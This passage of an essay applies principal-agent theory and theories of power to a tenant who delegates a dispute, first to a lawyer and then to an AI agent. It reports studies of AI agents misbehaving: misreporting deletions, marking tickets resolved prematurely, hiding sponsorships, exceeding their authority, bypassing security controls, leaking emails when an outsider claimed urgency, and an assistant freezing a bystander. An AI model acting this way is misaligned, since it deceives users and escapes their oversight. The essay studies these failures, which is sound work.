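Incentives can bring the lawyer's aims closer to Ana's. If she promises him a fifth of any compensation, he has more reason to fight for it. But he may then earn nothing if the landlord goes bankrupt, so he will probably want a larger share for taking that risk. Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell independently showed in 1979 that pay should depend on every outcome that carries information about what the delegate did. If the same landlord is clearing the whole building, Ana could base her lawyer's pay partly on how her settlement compares with her neighbours', so that she doesn't reward him for the landlord's generosity.

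Strong incentives also draw effort away from work they don't reward, a problem Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. The Nobel Prize page gives the example of teachers who may neglect creativity and independent thinking when their pay depends on test scores. A lawyer who earns a fifth of the compensation has no financial reason to find out whether Ana would prefer to stay.

A principal can monitor a delegate by checking some of the work (a "police patrol") or by waiting for others to complain (a "fire alarm"). Ana patrols if she reads every tenth letter. She relies on an alarm if she waits for her flatmate to complain that the lawyer has offered to give up both their rooms. Patrols take up her time, and complaints may come too late. Delegates can also manipulate what the principal sees, most simply by writing the progress reports themselves.

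The remaining remedy is to forbid some choices. This requires no payment or supervision, but it stops the delegate from making those choices even when they would be right.

### A lawyer who always wants to fight a little harder

Holmström introduced a model of such limits in 1977, and *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) uses its simplest version as a running example. The decision in this version is a number. For Ana, it could be how hard to press her case, where 0 means taking the landlord's first offer and 1 means going to court.

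The right number, θ, depends on the evidence, which only the lawyer can assess. As far as Ana knows, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the decision is y, she loses (y − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The lawyer charges by the hour and wants to fight a little harder than is good for her. He prefers θ + b, where b is his *bias*.

If Ana decides alone, her best choice is 1/2. Her expected loss is then the average of (1/2 − θ)², which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

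If she lets the lawyer decide, he always picks θ + b, so she always loses b². This is better than deciding alone when b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.289. With a bias of 0.1 she loses 0.01, so delegating removes 88 percent of the loss that her ignorance would have caused, compared with all of it if the lawyer were perfectly loyal.

Ana can do slightly better by forbidding any choice above 1 − b, here 0.9, perhaps by limiting the hours she will pay for. When θ is below 0.8, the cap makes no difference, and the lawyer picks θ + 0.1 as before. When θ is between 0.8 and 1, he wants more than 0.9 but has to choose 0.9. The average θ in those cases is 0.9, so Ana would have picked the same number herself if she had known only that θ was above 0.8. The cases below 0.8 contribute 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to her expected loss and the others about 0.0007, for a total of about 0.0087. In general,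 the expected loss with the best cap is b² − 4b³/3.

| Lawyer's bias b | Ana decides alone | Lawyer decides freely | Lawyer decides up to a cap of 1 − b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The cap makes little difference when the bias is small, but it matters a lot at 0.3, where Ana should hire the lawyer if she can cap his choices and otherwise would do better to guess. Giving the lawyer some discretion is worthwhile for any bias below 0.5. At 0.5 the cap is 1/2 and the lawyer always picks it, so Ana does no better than if she had decided alone.

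Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that a simple permitted range is the best rule when the delegate's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In other cases, a different rule can be better.

### Why not just ask for advice?

Ana might prefer to ask the lawyer for θ and make the decision herself. But if she took him at his word, he would exaggerate by 0.1, and if she corrected for that, he would exaggerate more. With a bias of 0.1, the most he can credibly tell her is whether θ is below or above 0.3. She then picks 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of whichever range he reports. He has no reason to lie, because when θ is exactly 0.3 he wants 0.4, halfway between her two choices. Her expected loss is about 0.031, three times what it would be if she let him decide.

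Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved more generally that a principal should hand over the decision instead of asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Although a veto gives her more options, it can reduce how much she benefits from the delegate's knowledge. For example, a lawyer who expects his client to refuse a proposal has reason to propose whatever she will accept, so she learns less about the evidence from his proposals.

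So far the lawyer has known θ from the start. Ball and Gao study a delegate who has to work to find it out, and who won't bother if the answer would hardly affect his choice among the options he is allowed. They find that the principal should sometimes forbid the delegate's favourite safe choice as well as the high ones. A lawyer who hasn't read the file would like to press the case moderately hard. If Ana rules that out, he has to choose between pressing too softly and pressing too hard, which gives him a stronger reason to read the file first.

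This also means that a small bias can help her. An unbiased lawyer's safe choice is the same as hers, so forbidding it leaves her much worse off whenever he fails to learn anything. She loses less by forbidding a slightly biased lawyer's safe choice, because she likes that choice less. Ball and Gao show that she would prefer the slightly biased lawyer when the effort of finding out falls within a certain range.

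### The right to decide and the decision

Ana usually keeps the right to make the final decision, since the lawyer needs her signature. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right *formal authority* and distinguish it from *real authority*, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the executives, who often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. The principal can reverse any decision but doesn't, because the people below her know more and she would probably choose something worse.

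In their model, the principal and the delegate each try to find out which of several projects are any good, and each learns either everything or nothing. If the principal learns everything, she picks her favourite. If only the delegate does, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead.

Suppose Ana has a 0.1 chance of working out which settlement is best for her, and her lawyer has a 0.9 chance of finding out what is available. The settlement he likes best is also best for her with probability 0.8, and otherwise worth nothing to her.

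| What happens | Probability | Ana gets her best settlement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana works it out herself | 0.1 | Yes |
| Only the lawyer knows, and his favourite is also hers | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 | Yes |
| Only the lawyer knows, and his favourite is not hers | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162 | No |
| Neither knows | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | No |

She gets her best settlement with probability 0.1 + 0.648 = 0.748, and only 0.1 of that comes from her own judgment.

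Her formal authority adds very little to her chance of success. Suppose she gives it up, so that the lawyer can settle without her signature and follows her suggestion only when he has learned nothing. If both work as hard as before, her chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Her right to decide had added only 0.018, because it matters only when both are informed and they disagree.

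Ana might even gain by giving up the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole find that handing over formal authority makes the delegate work harder, because a lawyer who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. If the lawyer's chance of finding out rose from 0.9 to 0.93, Ana's chance of success would be about 0.751, slightly higher than when she had that right.

More supervision can therefore make a delegate less useful. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with tax inspections, where everyone knows in advance what counts as cheating and more checks improve behaviour. Ana's lawyer is looking for something neither of them can describe yet, and her interference makes his search less rewarding. He might also hide what he knows if he fears she would use it to overrule him.

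In their model, a boss even has a reason to take on too many subordinates, because being overloaded leaves her no time to interfere, whereas she could break a promise not to. Urgency has a similar effect, since a boss who must decide quickly is more likely to approve whatever her subordinate proposes.

### Whose is the other 0.648?

If power requires direct control, only the 0.1 is Ana's. She signed the other settlements too, but she did not choose them by her own judgment. She also has little of what Pettit calls virtual control, because she can recognise a bad recommendation only one time in ten.

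Under Sen's definition, the answer depends on whether the lawyer's choice is what Ana would have chosen, and whether it came about *because* she would have chosen it. But it's unclear what she "would have chosen" means when she doesn't know the facts. Without the lawyer's knowledge of the evidence, she would press her case at 1/2 every time, and a lawyer who did the same would be useless to her. The definition makes sense for experts only if it refers to what she would choose with the lawyer's information and her own aims.

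The "because" is harder to satisfy. In the model, the lawyer recommends his own favourite, and the figure of 0.8 only describes how often it coincides with hers. There are at least two ways this could happen:

- One is the lawyer from the earlier example who pushes every tenant towards a quick buyout, which happens to be best for 80 percent of them.
- Another tries to work out what is best for each tenant, and gets it right 80 percent of the time whatever that is.

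Each lawyer gives the average client a 0.748 chance of success. With the first lawyer, a tenant for whom a buyout is best has a 0.91 chance, while one who should stay has a 0.1 chance, the same as her chance of working it out herself. With the second lawyer, both have a 0.748 chance. On Sen's view, then, Ana has effective freedom over the 0.648 that the second lawyer adds to her own 0.1 chance. The first lawyer adds the same amount on average, but Barry would call that gain luck.

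The same doubt applies to the lawyer who charges by the hour. His choice follows the evidence closely and, with a bias of 0.1, is near what Ana would want if she were informed. But if she decided for personal reasons that she wanted less of a fight, he would still pick θ + 0.1.

Ana can do something about this before she hires anyone. Aghion and Tirole mention that principals can bring their subordinates' aims closer to their own through recruitment, training and rules. Suppose Ana picks the buyout lawyer because she wants a buyout, and would have picked somebody else if she had wanted to stay. Her preference then explains why their aims match, and the 0.648 is at least partly her doing. But once she has hired him, his aims no longer depend on hers. If she changes her mind the following week, he will still recommend a buyout.

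### What changes with an AI delegate

Incentives work on lawyers because they want money and a good reputation. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an AI agent has no income, assets or reputation of its own to lose. Its training rewarded some behaviours and discouraged others, but the developer set those rewards and Ana can't change them. She pays the provider, which has many other customers.

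Selecting an agent is harder too. A user can look up how an AI agent scores on standard tests, but Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of 14 leading agents which found that reliability had improved less than accuracy over 18 months. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Ana therefore can't judge from a high score how likely the agent is to succeed on the one occasion she needs it.

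Limits on discretion carry over better, because Holmström's model assumes that the principal can only permit or forbid actions, not pay for them. She doesn't need to know the delegate's exact bias. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that when large errors are sufficiently worse for the principal than small ones, her best policy is to set the same cap for every delegate. But the limit needs to match the direction of the bias. If an AI agent tends to close cases too quickly, Ana needs to set a minimum for how hard it fights, because a maximum won't help.

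Ana's instructions will also leave things out, as every contract does. The economist Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 prize with Holmström, argued that when a contract can't specify what to do in every situation, it must specify who decides. Ana's one-line goal doesn't cover the damp, her flatmate or whether the agent may offer to move out early, and it doesn't specify who decides these matters. If the agent doesn't ask her, its training and the provider's rules will determine what it does. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring *delegation fidelity*, or how well the agent's behaviour matches the terms that users believe they set. A user could be happy with the settlement and still give a low score because the agent did something they hadn't permitted.

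In the usual models, the delegate knows what he did and may choose not to tell, but an AI agent may be unable to give an accurate account. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted some names. It had removed them from a memory file but did not distinguish that file from the text of the current session, where the names remained. They also cite a finding that the amount of computing a model uses on the same coding task can vary by a factor of 30, and that leading models underestimate how much they will use. Ana could ask a lawyer for an estimate and sue him if he lied, but an AI agent can give a false report without lying.

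### Several principals behind one agent

When Ana hires a lawyer, she knows who she has hired, even if the lawyer has divided loyalties. But several parties shape an AI agent's conduct, according to Cheong and colleagues. One company trains the model, another may host it, and a third may build the product around it. The user usually can't see the instructions these companies have given. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' paper, notes that developers' instructions override users' for reasons of safety and security. Some of these overrides protect other people, since an agent loyal only to its user would help her commit crimes.

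The same arrangement can serve commercial interests. Cheong and colleagues report tests of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The models did this mainly through omission and slanted presentation rather than outright lies, which is hard for a user to notice.

Outsiders can also interfere, because the agent handles everything it reads the same way, whoever wrote it. In another case from the paper, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal details after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. If Ana's landlord asked for her other correspondence and marked the request "urgent", her agent might send it.

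Holmström's model can show how a second principal affects the first. Suppose the AI agent compromises between Ana, who wants θ, and its provider, which wants θ + 0.4. If it gives the provider's aim a quarter of the weight, it will choose θ + 0.1, just like the lawyer who charges by the hour. Ana sees only a delegate with a slight bias. Now suppose an update she doesn't know about raises the provider's weight to three quarters, which increases the bias to 0.3. Without a cap, her loss would be 0.09, which is worse than if she had guessed without the agent. If she had kept the cap of 0.9 that suited the old bias, her loss would be about 0.063, which is still better than guessing.

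Real disputes between principals are more complicated. Aghion and Tirole, writing about ministries and company divisions, observe that when several principals with different aims share authority, their conflict may lead to more vetoes but may also let the subordinate play them off against each other. Something similar can happen with an AI agent even if it isn't scheming, because the more often its principals' instructions conflict, the more often it has to decide which to follow.

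### What users say goes wrong

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding and language models, dated from January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect, leaving out general complaints and cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. They built a list of 23 types of failure from samples of the posts, then used a language model to search the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

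| Group of failures | Share of the 6,623 |
| --- | --- |
| Running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% |
| Departing from instructions or an agreed plan, or planning badly | 26.8% |
| Misreporting its actions, surroundings, tools or sources | 17.3% |
| Exceeding its authority, or asking permission when it needn't | 15.7% |
| Overconfidence, flattery and similar faults | 6.8% |
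| Exposing private information | 2.5% |
| Meeting a target without achieving its purpose | 1.9% |

Many of these are what the theory would predict from a delegate nobody can watch. One user's agent reported updating 15 files when it had missed one. Another company measured a customer support agent by how fast it resolved requests, and the agent began marking them resolved before customers confirmed it. This resembles the teachers who neglect whatever the tests don't measure, though the agent had no salary at stake. A badly chosen target can apparently distort an AI agent's work even if pay and punishment don't influence the agent.

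The shares don't show how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys or surprises them and can't report failures they didn't notice. When the researchers checked the language model against their own reading, it was nearly always right about the failures it flagged, but it missed about a third. Over the 18 months, departures from instructions and plans fell from 31 percent of reported failures to 21 percent, while the share of complaints about wasted time and resources grew.

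The researchers then surveyed 73 people who often delegate to AI agents. Only 36 described a specific failure when asked to recall one. Each person then read short scenarios about five of the 23 types, and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. This produced 365 ratings, with 14 to 17 people rating each type. The scenarios reminded people of many failures they had forgotten. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

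Participants generally thought that the more serious types of failure were harder to notice. Across the 23 types, the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed. The serious failures that people expected to miss included bypassing security controls and taking a major step without asking. These are opinions from a small group of experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers, and people may assume that whatever they can't see must be bad. Those who had lived through a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did those who had only read about it, but someone who had suffered a failure without noticing would have said they had never experienced it.

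If the participants are right, agency slack is greatest where it can do the most harm. Ana would then be least likely to catch the worst of the ten unwanted acts among her agent's hundred.

Participants' most common proposal for the longer term was to rewrite their instructions, which made up 36 percent of the remedies among those who had experienced the failure. They tended to propose checking the work themselves when an agent had misreported it, and restricting what the agent could do when it had exceeded its authority. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest such restrictions, while people who had experienced it relied more on instructions and checking. Restrictions may work better for failures that are hard to see, because an agent without access to Ana's bank details can't share them, whether or not she is watching.

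## Is power exercised through others power over them?

Thomas Hobbes thought that having people who will act for you is a form of power. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, the tenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he distinguished natural powers, such as strength, prudence and eloquence, from *instrumental* powers, such as riches, reputation and friends. People acquire instrumental powers through their natural powers or by luck, and use them to get more power. "To have servants, is power; to have friends, is power", he wrote, because they are "strengths united". *Hobbes and the Question of Power* explains that people do many things through friends and riches rather than directly with their own faculties.

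Servants help out of obedience, while friends help because they are willing. Hobbes listed both as forms of power, but he drew a similar distinction between larger groups. He held that the greatest human power combines the powers of most people. In a commonwealth, one ruler decides how to use them all, while in a faction each member still decides how to use his own.

According to Lukes and Haglund, Brian Barry counted having powerful friends who happen to share one's interests as luck rather than power. Hobbes didn't need to separate the two, because he counted good luck as an instrumental power too.

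### Power over the helper

Ana is paying her lawyer to write to her landlord this afternoon. Without the fee, the lawyer would be working for someone else. Ana has power over the lawyer by Robert Dahl's definition, because she can get him to do something he would not otherwise do. This may seem a strange way to describe hiring a lawyer, and theorists disagree about whether it is useful.

Peter Morriss treats power as an ability to bring about outcomes, so for him power over someone is just one such ability, the ability to bring about what that person does. Steven Lukes uses "power over" people for power that harms their interests, and contrasts it with the power that good parents and teachers use for others' benefit. In Lukes's sense, Ana has no power over a lawyer who is glad to have the work.

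In a passage quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*, Pamela Pansardi argues that power-to and power-over "refer to the same social facts", because both consist in changing someone's incentives and obtaining an outcome. Ana's fee fits this account well, since it changes the lawyer's incentives and gets her a settlement. The argument works less well for a friend who would have helped anyway, because Ana gets the same settlement without changing his incentives.

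Abizadeh thinks people who reduce all social power to power-over have confused it with power *despite resistance*. Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, treated power as the capacity to overcome resistance, and many later theorists followed him. But Ana's lawyer, unlike her landlord, doesn't resist her.

Abizadeh also argues that having power *with* people is compatible with having power *over* them, and that each can be the basis of the other. An employer's power over her servants can let her do more with their help. If all the tenants in Ana's building agree to refuse the landlord's offers, their power with one another may give them power over him.

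| Who helps | Power with their help? | Power over them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's lawyer | Yes | Yes in Dahl's sense, but not in Lukes's if he is glad of the work |
| Tenants' office that follows each tenant's wishes | Yes for Abizadeh, even if she does nothing | Not unless she can make it act, for instance by suing |
| Tenants' office that always wins compensation | No, because it ignores what she wants | No, though the city council may have it |
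| Volunteers who help Sen's disabled woman | Yes, while they are willing | No |
| Servants who must obey her | Yes | Yes, and it may be domination if they can't leave |

The woman in Sen's example therefore has the same power-to whether or not she has power over her servants. Sen left the servants' own freedom aside, but her power over them depends on it. Servants who are well paid and could easily find other work give up little by obeying her, but those who would starve if she dismissed them can hardly refuse.

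A principal and a delegate can also have power over each other. Ana can get the lawyer to write letters he would not otherwise write. By describing the landlord's offer as her last chance, he can get her to sign an agreement she would not otherwise sign.

### Do the helpers have the power instead?

The sociologist Bruno Latour went further in *The power of associations* (1986). He argued that a ruler who has power but isn't using it makes nothing happen, and that when the ruler does use it, the people who carry out the order are the ones acting. It is therefore hard to find anything the ruler does with this power beyond speaking.

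Latour contrasted two pictures of how an order spreads. In the first, the person who gives the order supplies its force, like someone throwing a ball, and we only need to explain why it slows down. In the second, which Latour preferred, the order moves only because each person who receives it does something with it, and any of them may alter it, add to it or drop it. On this view, we can't explain why people obey by saying that the ruler is powerful, because their obedience is what makes the ruler powerful.

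A French electric car project illustrates the point. *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power* (Mladenović and Prodanović, 2026) summarises a study of it by Latour's colleague Michel Callon. In 1973, the French electricity company EDF planned an electric vehicle and the kind of society that would use it. EDF enlisted government ministries, local transport authorities, scientists and the carmaker Renault, which was to make the bodywork. Renault later withdrew and pursued its own vision of the industry's future. The project resulted in a commercial vehicle with lead-acid batteries that had only limited use.

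One can accept all this about EDF and still reject Latour's conclusion about rulers. He is right that the helpers perform the actions, but that doesn't show that they have the power instead of the ruler. If power can be a capacity to get outcomes with assistance, as Abizadeh argues, the ruler exercises it partly through other people's work. A ruler can also have power without using it.

We can also ask whose wishes the outcome follows. The lawyer may do almost all the work on the letters, but if Ana changed her aim, the letters would change too. She wouldn't change it just because he preferred a different one. EDF lacked this kind of power over Renault, which had its own aims and could act on them.

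Some orders also arrive almost unaltered, though this can take a lot of work. Mladenović and Prodanović describe John Law's research on how Portugal controlled ships that sailed far beyond the reach of its government. Law concluded that Portugal needed "documents, devices, and drilled people" that would keep their form and work as intended at a distance. A sailor trained to find his position with an astrolabe still took the measurements himself, but his training left him less room to depart from the plan. Mladenović and Prodanović think that Latour's approach traces such connections well, but that it needs to draw on critical social theory to deal with domination and inequality.

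Latour's argument is still a useful warning against assuming that an order has its intended effect. If Ana gives an instruction to an AI agent, and it hands parts of the work to two other agents, she has to find out what each agent did with her instruction.

### Does delegation give power away?

Barry Barnes, another sociologist, made a more limited claim in 1988. He thought that having power meant having *discretion* over how a capacity for action is used. A superior who delegates *authority* keeps that discretion while the subordinate carries out the task, whereas a superior who delegates *power* gives the discretion to the subordinate.

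Suppose a clerk at the tenants' office must send a standard letter whenever a tenant returns a certain form. The clerk has authority but no power in Barnes's sense, because someone else decided what to send and when. Ana's lawyer decides these things himself, so she has given him power. Her form-filling program is like the clerk, and her AI agent, which chooses its own steps, is more like the lawyer. Barnes's distinction suggests that delegating is more useful to the principal when the delegate makes more of her decisions, but that she also gives up more of her discretion.

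The best reply is that a person has discretion over many things at once, and can give up some of it to get more elsewhere. Suppose Ana would lose the flat and get nothing if she argued the case alone, whatever she wrote. She would have full discretion over thirty letters, but none over the result. If a lawyer could win either the flat or three months' rent, letting him write the letters would give her a choice between the two.

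Barnes's point holds better when the delegate also has discretion over the aim. The lawyer who pushes every tenant towards a buyout decides how to pursue Ana's case and, in effect, what outcome to seek. Choices about means can also settle the aim. If the AI agent starts by telling the landlord that Ana is willing to move, it may already have ruled out her staying.

### Counting the same power twice

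If Ana can get four months' rent through her lawyer, is the power to get it hers or still the lawyer's?

One answer is that a person who works for another keeps his ability and sells its use. Hobbes wrote that a man's worth is his price, meaning "so much as would be given for the use of his power". The buyer sets this price, so a good general is expensive in wartime and much cheaper in peacetime, even though he can command soldiers just as well.

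Hobbes was less clear about rulers. Read (1991), in *Thomas Hobbes Power in the State of Nature*, quotes Hobbes's statement that the power of subjects "vanisheth" in the presence of the sovereign's. Read asks why it should, since Hobbes also thought that a monarch's riches and power come only from the subjects. A plausible explanation is that the subjects are as strong as before, but someone else now decides how to use their strength. Adding the strength of the king's army to the strength of its soldiers would therefore count the same strength twice.

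An example from Abizadeh suggests that a delegate can keep a great deal of power even without aims of his own. A devout tyrant wants only to carry out his religious adviser's directives and doesn't care what happens to his subjects. Their well-being still depends entirely on what he does, and Abizadeh thinks the tyrant exercises immense power. The adviser presumably has immense power too.

So both the principal and the delegate can have power over the same outcome, but adding their powers together can count that outcome twice. Suppose Ana would get nothing without her lawyer, and he could do nothing without her instructions. If we credit each of them with what would be lost without them, each gets credit for four months' rent. That adds up to eight months' rent, although the landlord pays only four.

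The same method can also give a total that is too low. In another of Abizadeh's examples, three assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. Any two of them could have done it, but none could have done it alone. If any one of them had not pushed, the car would still have gone over, so each gets no credit, and the total for a successful murder is zero. For this reason, Abizadeh rejects Dahl's requirement that a person with power must make a difference to what would otherwise happen. He points out that three pairs could have pushed the car over, and that each assassin is needed in two of them. He concludes that each was a partial cause and had some power together with the others.

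Ana can get four months' rent by hiring the lawyer, so it would be bad advice to tell her that her power is worth only two. We could split the credit so that it adds up correctly, with two months' rent for each of them, but that would answer a different question from how much she can get.

Sums of power do make sense if we ask what people can achieve *together*. Suppose Ana's lawyer has forty clients and can prepare only one emergency hearing this afternoon. Any client could get it by asking, provided the others don't ask. Adding up what each could get gives forty hearings, but together they can get only one. Someone measuring how well a city protects its tenants should count one hearing. Ana should also find out how many other clients are likely to call.

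Under some definitions of power, people can't all gain it at once. In 1640, Hobbes called power "the excess" of one man's power above another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. If Ana and her landlord hired equally good lawyers, neither would gain power in this sense. But both might gain abilities that they don't use against each other, such as understanding the lease.

### When the delegate is an AI

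If the helper is an AI agent, that can change both whose power is counted and whether Ana has power over her helper. On Abizadeh's account, only something that can want things has power. If an AI agent doesn't want anything, it has no power of its own to count alongside Ana's, however much it can do. The company that provides the agent does have aims, and some of the power may be the company's.

A provider can also run many copies of an AI agent, so forty users might all get help at once. But those users may still want the same thing. If all forty are looking for a flat and only one is vacant, better agents won't help any more of them find a home.

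Ana may also have power over nobody when she uses an AI agent. This may be better for the people who would otherwise be her servants. But a ruler who relies on people to carry out orders needs their cooperation, and Renault's withdrawal shows how much a reluctant partner can disrupt. If an AI could do the work of the clerks and soldiers, the ruler would have power over fewer helpers but might have more power over everybody else, because fewer people could refuse.

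Abizadeh's formula mentions only the people who assist and the people who resist, so anyone who does neither is hard to fit into it. Suppose Ana's AI agent agrees to hand back the whole flat, and her flatmate loses his room. He didn't help the agent, and he didn't resist because nobody had told him. In *Partners and Patients*, Kolodny (2023) proposes replacing the people who resist with *patients*, the people affected by the exercise of power. He also objects that Abizadeh's formula makes all power social. It applies even when nobody helps or resists, so it would count the ability of someone alone on an island to lift a stone as social power. On Kolodny's version, Ana's power has no human partners but at least two patients, the landlord and the flatmate.

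### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI assistant can reduce a third party's control even if nobody wants it to. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. The paper studies the problem in a simulation with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a goal square, and whenever one succeeded, a new goal appeared elsewhere. Walls and boxes could block their way.

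The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. In every layout, they trained the assistant with each of two aims. One was to maximise the user's *empowerment*, roughly how much the user's own moves affect where the user ends up. The other was to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither aim involved the bystander. The researchers then measured whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

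| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost control: aim was the user's empowerment | Bystander lost control: aim was the user's inferred goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The middling percentages are less alarming than they look, because the paper counts any loss of empowerment, however small. An assistant as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would score about 50 percent. The 96 percent is well above that. When the assistant could freeze the bystander and was pursuing the user's inferred goal, it froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal.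 The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them. The comparison may also have made this assistant look better than it was, because an assistant acting at random would presumably freeze the bystander now and then too.

In one of the worst layouts, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but learned to leave it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

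Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so someone still has to decide how much the user should give up. The simulated people always took the shortest route and never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant, whereas a real colleague who could never get a meeting room would complain.

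In these simulations, the assistant interfered with the bystander on the user's behalf, but the user had not asked it to. On Abizadeh's account, whether the user had power over the bystander depends partly on what the user foresaw and accepted. Abizadeh thinks members of the upper classes exercise power when their actions foreseeably help to keep others poor, even if they regret it, as long as they would rather carry on than stop.

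The same reasoning applies to Ana's flatmate. If the AI agent gives up his room without telling her, she has helped to cause his loss but hasn't exercised power over him. She does exercise power over him if the agent first tells her that the landlord will pay an extra month's rent for an empty flat, and she lets the deal go ahead even though she feels bad about it.

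## When does a representative's act count as your own?

The AI agent, acting in Ana's name, made the agreement that led to her flatmate losing his room. Whether that agreement counts as her act is a separate question from whether she exercised power over him. If her lawyer had made the same agreement within his instructions, the landlord could hold her to it as though she had made it herself. An act can therefore be Ana's own in the sense that it binds her and she must answer for it, even if she had little say in it.

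### Hobbes on actors and authors

Thomas Hobbes analysed this kind of ownership in chapter 16 of *Leviathan*. He traced the word "person" to the Latin *persona*, a mask worn on stage, and described a representative as an *actor* whose words and deeds may belong to someone else, the *author*. Hobbes compared owning an action to owning goods. The author has the right to do something and *authorizes* the actor by giving him a commission or licence to do it on the author's behalf.

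If Ana authorizes her lawyer to settle for at least three months' rent and he settles for three, the agreement binds her as if she had negotiated it herself. It doesn't bind her if he settles for two, because she never authorized that. Hobbes thought that people who don't check a representative's authority bargain with him at their own risk, and that if he only pretends to have authority, the bargain binds only him.

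In these cases Ana has some control over which acts count as hers, because she sets the limits. But Hobbes was mainly interested in the state, where he thought people should set no limits on the ruler's authority. Each person authorizes everything the ruler does, on condition that everyone else does the same. Every subject is then an author of all the ruler's acts, so Hobbes concluded that a subject who accuses the ruler of injuring him is accusing himself.

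Suppose the ruler decides to demolish Ana's building. On Hobbes's account she is an author of the demolition, even though she objects to it, nobody asked her about it, and she can't withdraw her authorization. She has no control over it, and no effective freedom in Sen's sense either, since the ruler would have demolished the building whatever she wanted.

Ulysses used his power when he had his crew tie him to the mast. He told them what to do, so his wishes explain what they did while he was tied up. One could reply that Ana likewise used her power when she authorized the ruler, but the ruler can't learn what she wants from an unlimited authorization. Hobbes would say that the ruler provides the peace she wanted. That may be so, but peace is only one of her wishes, and a ruler who wanted peace for his own reasons would provide it whatever she wanted.

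People can also have effective freedom without being authors. The attentive tenants' office fights for what Ana wants although she never authorized it, and the doctors of Sen's unconscious patient follow her wishes although she never authorized them to. Hobbes similarly says that children and the insane can be represented by guardians but can't be authors of what those guardians do as long as they lack the use of reason.

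### What authorization leaves out

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin called Hobbes's view "formalistic" because it defines representation by an authorization given before the representative does anything. Other writers had tried to correct Hobbes with an *accountability* view, which defines a representative as someone who will have to answer to the people he acts for, usually at an election. Pitkin thought this view had the same fault, because it also leaves out what the representative does in the role. A member of parliament who does nothing for a four-year term and then loses his seat has been authorized and held to account, but he has not represented anyone.

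The prospect of being voted out can influence what a representative does, but only if he wants to keep his seat and voters pay enough attention to know what he has done. When both conditions hold, voters have some of what Pettit calls virtual control.

Pitkin also considered representatives who *stand for* people by resembling them. Suppose a city council has the same proportion of tenants as the city. A councillor who rents a flat probably wants much the same things as Ana. But if he votes for rent control because of his own rent, her wishes have no influence on him, and Brian Barry would call her lucky to have him there.

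Pitkin defined political representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". In her view, the representative must use some judgment, and the people he represents must be capable of judgment too. Otherwise he would merely be looking after them. He may sometimes go against their wishes, but not persistently, and he needs a good reason based on their interests. They needn't constantly want something from him, but he must be ready to respond when they do.

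This comes much closer to effective freedom than authorization does. If the representative would change course when the voters' wishes changed, what he does depends on those wishes even when nobody writes to him. But responding to people's interests is not quite the same as responding to their wishes. A representative with an excellent explanation of why rent control is bad for tenants can meet Pitkin's standard while voting against what nearly all of them want. On Sen's definition, the tenants have effective freedom only if they would agree with him once they knew what he knows.

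### Instructions or judgment

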